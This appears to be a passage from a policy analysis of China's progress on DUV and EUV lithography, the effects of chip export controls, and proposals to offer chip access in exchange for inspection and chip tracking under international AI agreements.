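Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had delivered its first five immersion scanners for testing in fabs by July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, although The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* calls this mass production. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or accuracy.

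The EUV project is at an earlier stage. TrendForce, summarising a Reuters investigation, reported that a prototype completed in early 2025 could produce EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The builders used parts from old ASML machines, and TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* lists matching the quality of Zeiss's mirrors as one of the main obstacles. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's first sources for commercial production were in the 250-watt class, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, and Langdao appears to measure its output at a point where the reading is higher.

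The most detailed public forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026. One of its methods matches each Chinese prototype to an ASML machine at a similar stage and adds the time that ASML and its customers then needed:

immersion DUV for 7 nm: 2025 + 8 to 11 years = 2033 to 2036

EUV for 5 nm: 2025 + 12 to 14 years = 2037 to 2039

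A second method, which starts from when each country began working on lithography, widens the ranges to 2032–2038 and 2037–2044. The bank UBS is more optimistic about China's immersion machines, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). However, UBS forecasts when China will build immersion machines in volume, whereas the AI Futures Project forecasts when China will use them to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale.

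| Machine | State in 2026 | UBS | AI Futures Project | If China needs half of ASML's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Five in fab tests | 2028–2031 | 2032–2038 | 2029–2031 |
| EUV | Prototype, no chips reported | Unlikely before 2036 | 2037–2044 | 2031–2032 |

The last column applies the first method at double speed. China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers, and can take existing machines apart. The third phase of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, with lithography as one target. AI systems can now write much of the software and may reduce the number of physical experiments needed. The AI Futures Project considers the effect of AI one of the largest uncertainties, and that uncertainty is a good reason not to plan around the later dates alone.

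ASML could draw on Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led their fields, and on the world's best chipmakers as test customers. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography. The leading Chinese maker of coating and developing machines has reached 28 nanometres and is aiming for 14. A Chinese scanner would therefore still need Japanese supplies to make advanced chips, and Japan could stop production even after the Netherlands no longer could.

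Forecasters should give more weight to fabs' repeat orders than to announcements. CSIS notes that rumours of Chinese 5-nanometre tools circulated for years and proved false. SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre scanner in 2011 but has never sold it commercially.

### Designing around lithography

Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them, and shortens the wires between them. The first Ascend processor to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process, so LogicFolding would help Huawei avoid some of the limits of immersion DUV but still leave it behind Nvidia.

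Tsinghua University is working on a more radical alternative, a particle accelerator that would produce EUV light. If it worked, China would not need to copy ASML's light source, but it would still need the mirrors, resist and the rest of the scanner.

Know-how is also spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. A control on SMIC's plants will become less effective as other companies learn to make the same chips, even if China's chipmaking machines do not improve.

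### Do wider controls speed up Chinese rivals?

ASML argues that a wider ban would push China to build its own machines sooner. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead, as Hindustan Times points out. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives the best evidence for ASML's claim. China's 2015 industrial plan fell far short of its target, and chipmakers showed little interest in the more advanced Chinese equipment. The allied controls then spurred both the government and the industry to act.

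The change in customers' behaviour may matter more than the extra money. Chinese toolmakers need feedback from production lines, and a fab has little reason to let them test on its line while it can buy from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine. SMIC began testing one in 2025.

Supporters of wider controls reply that China was committed to self-sufficiency anyway. The state set up SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines and started a second lithography programme in 2008, long before the United States restricted chip tools. ChinaTalk considers it a weak argument that controls speed up Chinese toolmakers, though it accepts that the MATCH Act could increase the use of Chinese etching and deposition tools. Controls can also slow a rival down, because engineers cannot properly test a Chinese EUV machine without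 advanced etching and inspection tools.

The argument about research money is weak for now, since ASML's profits rose sharply in the first nine months of 2026 while China's share of its machine sales fell. The argument could become stronger as the Chinese market grows. TrendForce cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on fab equipment in China will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. If Chinese firms' share of that spending rises in a straight line to Yole's 39%, foreign firms' sales in China would still grow from about $33 billion to $41 billion over the same period. A wide ban would put much of that revenue at risk.

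An export control can gain time even if it leads a rival to develop its own equipment sooner. Suppose that China would have its own volume-ready immersion scanner in 2036 without a ban, and that a ban starting in 2027 brings this forward to 2032. Chinese fabs would go without new scanners for five years. Foreign makers would then face a strong competitor, and their governments would lose the chokepoint, four years earlier than without the ban. Someone who expects the next five years to settle the contest in AI would probably accept that tradeoff.

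A separate Chinese supply chain would also hinder governments that might later want to limit AI development everywhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that tracking new AI chips is feasible because so few plants and suppliers can make them. A separate chain would make such tracking harder, and the earlier it developed, the less time governments would have to agree on tracking.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

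If controls speed up substitution, Chinese firms should gain more in restricted tools than in similar unrestricted ones. The available figures don't show this clearly. CSET found that China's world market share rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024 in both dry etching and wafer polishing (CMP). Japan's 2023 list includes three types of etching tool and no CMP tools. This suggests that Chinese firms can advance in tools that aren't listed, but the comparison is a weak test, because American rules covered any tool bound for an advanced fab and buyers may have feared wider restrictions.

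Orders for Aishengna's scanners would be more informative, because some Chinese fabs can still buy ASML's older immersion machines. If those fabs order many Chinese scanners anyway, state pressure is probably enough to create demand without a ban. If only fabs that ASML cannot supply place large orders, the controls are the more likely cause.

Analysts could also check purchase records from after the United States lifted its short-lived 2025 controls on chip design software, to see whether even a brief restriction drives Chinese customers away for good. To test the argument about research, they could watch whether toolmakers cut their research budgets when Chinese sales fall, especially in a slump.

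### Would control by several governments last longer?

Emily Weinstein predicted in NBR's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* (2022) that the American controls would work in the short term but could become counterproductive unless other countries joined. Her reasoning fits the rule that a control lasts until either another foreign supplier offers a substitute or the target builds its own.

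Suppose foreign rivals would need two years to replace American tools and Chinese firms would need ten. If the United States acts alone, its control lasts two years. If all the supplier countries join, China might respond to the shock by spending more and finish in six years, but the control would still last three times as long. Joint control would be shorter only if the added motive cut China's time from ten years to less than two.

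A joint ban adds less time when Chinese firms are already close to matching the restricted tool. If they need only three years to match a type of etching tool, and a joint ban cuts that to two, the control lasts no longer than the American one would have. The other governments would have given up their firms' sales, and the only benefit would be a more complete shortage in China while the control lasted.

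EUV differs because ASML has no foreign rival to bring into the controls. Cooperation helps by making China's own EUV machine harder to build. China's prototype reportedly contains parts from ASML's suppliers and from Nikon and Canon, bought partly through intermediaries. Germany and Japan can do more than the Netherlands to stop the trade in optics and other parts, so control by several governments may lengthen China's development time as well as strengthen its motive to build the machine.

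The supplier governments could also give Chinese fabs less reason to take a risk on domestic scanners by leaving some machines on sale. Weinstein suggested denying China EUV while letting ASML sell it more mature equipment, which would preserve both the chokepoint and much of the company's income. This would weaken the fabs' motive only if they expected the sales to continue. After several rounds of tightening since 2022, they have little reason to trust a promise of continued sales from Washington alone. A promise that no single government could break would be more believable, though the governments might still break it together.

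## Offering access in exchange for inspection

Supplier governments have mostly used their chokepoints to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines away from China. They could instead allow sales to any state, including China, that accepts common rules on using the chips and lets outsiders check that it follows them. They would still need the power to block a sale, but a buyer could get the block lifted by passing an inspection. Nobody has tried this with chips, so the evidence comes from proposals and from experience with nuclear materials.

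### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would likewise bar its members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any state without a certified system for regulating advanced AI.

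The agreement would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their firms control the main steps in making advanced chips. Any other state could join as a buyer if it tracked its advanced chips and regulated frontier training runs, which use more computing power than any before them. Developers would notify their government before such a run, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let independent experts test it. A new International AI Agency would set common standards and check that states met them.

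A state that did not comply could not import the best chips in bulk, but members could reassess it once it did. Belfield doubts that stockpiling would help such a state much, because each generation of chips soon goes out of date. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM is running out, which partly supports his view.

He also argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 makers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. This is encouraging because governments have coordinated nuclear controls despite having many more firms to watch. But the count leaves out substitutes, such as the older machines SMIC uses instead of EUV.

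### Tracing chips from the factory

Belfield would start with a register that gave every advanced AI chip a unique identity. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to set it up. Each holder would answer for a chip until it recorded a transfer, and auditors would make random checks. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and auditors look for n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

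1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An inspector who checks 60 chips at random has a 95% chance of discovering a diversion if 5% of the chips are missing, but only a 45% chance if 1% are missing. Belfield expects random audits to be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. That is reasonable for one large diversion, but a buyer who took a few chips from each of many data centres would be harder to catch.

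Later chips could also help prove their location. A server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. They found that most of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research, though inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

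Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Members would deny transfers outside the system by default and halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track. Because there are so few plants to watch, Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient for new chips.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. A data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) can usually be identified in satellite images by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 is harder to identify because its cooling units look like those on hotels and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

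The analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out sovereignty, commercial objections and how the United States and China would check each other. Those omissions matter most for the rule on halting fabs, because if China stayed outside the agreement, inspectors could not track SMIC's plants and members could not make SMIC stop production.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give China a role from the start in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. Their draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site.

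The two limits work together, because a small group of chips takes a long time to reach the ban:

time = operations / (chips × operations per second × share of top speed)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 would take 12 days. A building holding 1,000 H100s might not be recognisable in satellite images, so the treaty would depend on finding hidden chips as well as tracking new ones.

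| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safe and secure development of frontier AI | No superintelligence until it is safe |
| Who checks | International AI Agency | Technical body under a US–China council |
| AI chips for members | Certified states may buy | Presumption of approval, with tracking |
| Chipmaking machines for members | Same test, for the most advanced equipment | Council must agree to each transfer |
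| Non-members | No bulk sales of the best chips | Presumption of denial for chips and machines |

The council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. Neither could release a machine alone, so this would partly meet the strong reading of "multilateral". But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have no vote unless the council expanded. The Dutch government could presumably still refuse ASML a licence, but it could no longer approve a sale unless both Washington and Beijing agreed. The rule also covers sales within a country, so China could block a scanner for Intel's American fabs, and the United States could block a Chinese scanner for SMIC.

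Consensus also weakens the inspections. The council must approve any surprise visit to a suspected site, so the United States and China could each block visits to their own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. A government that vetoed a visit would at least arouse suspicion.

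Both schemes require that a few plants make most chips and that inspectors trusted by buyers and suppliers can trace the plants' output. Barnett makes similar assumptions, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. But Barnett helped write the draft treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their system from it, so their agreement is not independent support.

### Members that build capacity and then leave

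A state could join, buy chips for several years and then leave with them. Suppose a member has 4 million AI chips and replaces a quarter of them each year. If it leaves and can no longer import chips, it will have 3 million after one year and none after four. If it has a fab that makes a million a year, it can maintain its stock of 4 million.

This is why the draft treaty is stricter about machines than about chips. Before approving a machine, the council must consider whether the buyer might divert it or withdraw from the treaty. The council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member can build up a large reserve.

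A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. A government that wanted to leave so it could use them would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Their draft allows sabotage or military force as a last resort against a state that tries to build superintelligence. That threat would be hard to make credible against China or the United States, since both have nuclear weapons.

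Locks built into the chips might work better. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed certificate and slow down or stop without it. The draft treaty paper suggests requiring several governments' approval for chips to keep running, or letting the United States and China shut off each other's data centres.

But such a lock could also hurt a member that had obeyed the rules. Suppose five governments must all renew the certificate, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year. An honest member would have about a 10% chance of losing the use of its chips that year (1 − 0.98⁵). If it took three refusals to stop the chips, the chance would be below one in 10,000. Allied governments influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller, but requiring a majority would still protect honest members better. A majority rule would also make it harder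 to stop a member that had broken the rules.

Renting out computing power avoids some of this difficulty. Barnett wants governments to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage those buyers to use large data centres remotely. A member that rented would have no chips to keep when it left, though it would depend heavily on the country hosting the data centre.

### What would supplier governments gain?

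Supplier governments can already refuse sales, and under an access agreement they would lose some freedom to relax their rules or trade them for concessions. Belfield thinks they would accept this because they share concerns about China and value their alliance with the United States. He also expects them to worry about unsafe AI from other countries and about a "compute haven" that attracts developers by regulating less.

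These motives depend on how dangerous governments think advanced AI is. Scher and Thiergart point out that cooperation may not be necessary while strong export controls and good security preserve the American lead. The US government could then regulate frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a time. A government that worries mainly about China's military has little reason to lift a ban in exchange for inspections.

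The commercial gains would also be uneven. If China qualified, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers could sell far more there. Toolmakers would gain less under the draft treaty, because the council would have to approve each machine. The draft also restricts research into better chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips, and ASML and TSMC earn much of their profit from such improvements. Belfield's agreement depends on that progress continuing, because a state that cannot buy new chips falls behind only if they are better than the ones it already has.

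### Would China accept the terms?

China has good reason to distrust an agreement in which its rivals decide whether it may buy advanced chips. It could open its data centres to inspectors, pass every test and still lose its supply in a dispute over something else. Belfield replies that the existing controls cut China off completely, while his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. That reply is weaker now that the United States lets Nvidia sell China the H200. To persuade China to accept inspections, suppliers would have to offer something better than it can already get without being inspected.

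Belfield doesn't expect China to join the inspection agency at first, because the United States and China are hostile to each other, China objects to the chip controls, and the allies fear espionage. The offer would therefore initially affect mainly countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Belfield accepts that they might resent it, as some countries resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for allowing only some states to have a dangerous technology.

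For a restricted state, joining makes sense if:

chance that supply continues × value of access > cost of accepting inspection

If access is worth 100 to the state and the burden of inspection is 60, the state needs to be more than 60% confident in its suppliers. If its own chips already provide 30 of that value, access adds only 70, and the required confidence rises to about 86%. Each improvement in Chinese chipmaking therefore makes it harder to persuade China to accept inspections. Inspection rules may also take too long to negotiate. The IAEA agreed its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding, while according to some forecasts, China will be making its own immersion scanners in volume within a few years.

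The draft treaty does more to earn China's trust because it gives China a veto and presumes approval for chip sales between members. But the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and, as Scher and colleagues concede, give up its lead in AI. They say neither country is worried enough about superintelligence to agree to this yet.

Barnett expects military data centres to be especially difficult to inspect. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The treaties show that rivals can inspect each other's most sensitive sites, but they are weaker evidence that China would accept inspection in exchange for chips. The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals were roughly equal, while the United States is well ahead of China in advanced chips.

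### Depending on Taiwan

A concentrated supply chain is easier to inspect, but it also means a war, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced logic chips. Barnett calls the concentration a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. He also warns that a war between the United States and China would rule out an inspection agreement and push both countries to develop stronger AI.

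At minimum, Belfield recommends that governments send chipmaking machines only to places likely to accept inspections later. Taiwan's allies could still reduce the danger by building more fabs in the United States, Japan or Germany, without making chips much harder to trace. Ten plants in four cooperative countries would need more inspectors than ten in one, but a single disaster could not stop them all. The extra fabs would be expensive, and Belfield notes that TSMC plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan despite American subsidies.

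Taiwan's legal status is another obstacle. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Their voting rule would make that arrangement much harder for Taiwan to accept, because China could use its veto on the council to stop TSMC from buying new machines. Giving Taiwan a seat would solve that problem, but Beijing would almost certainly object. The treaty could instead approve replacement machines automatically for plants already under inspection, so that China could block TSMC from expanding but not from maintaining its existing fabs.
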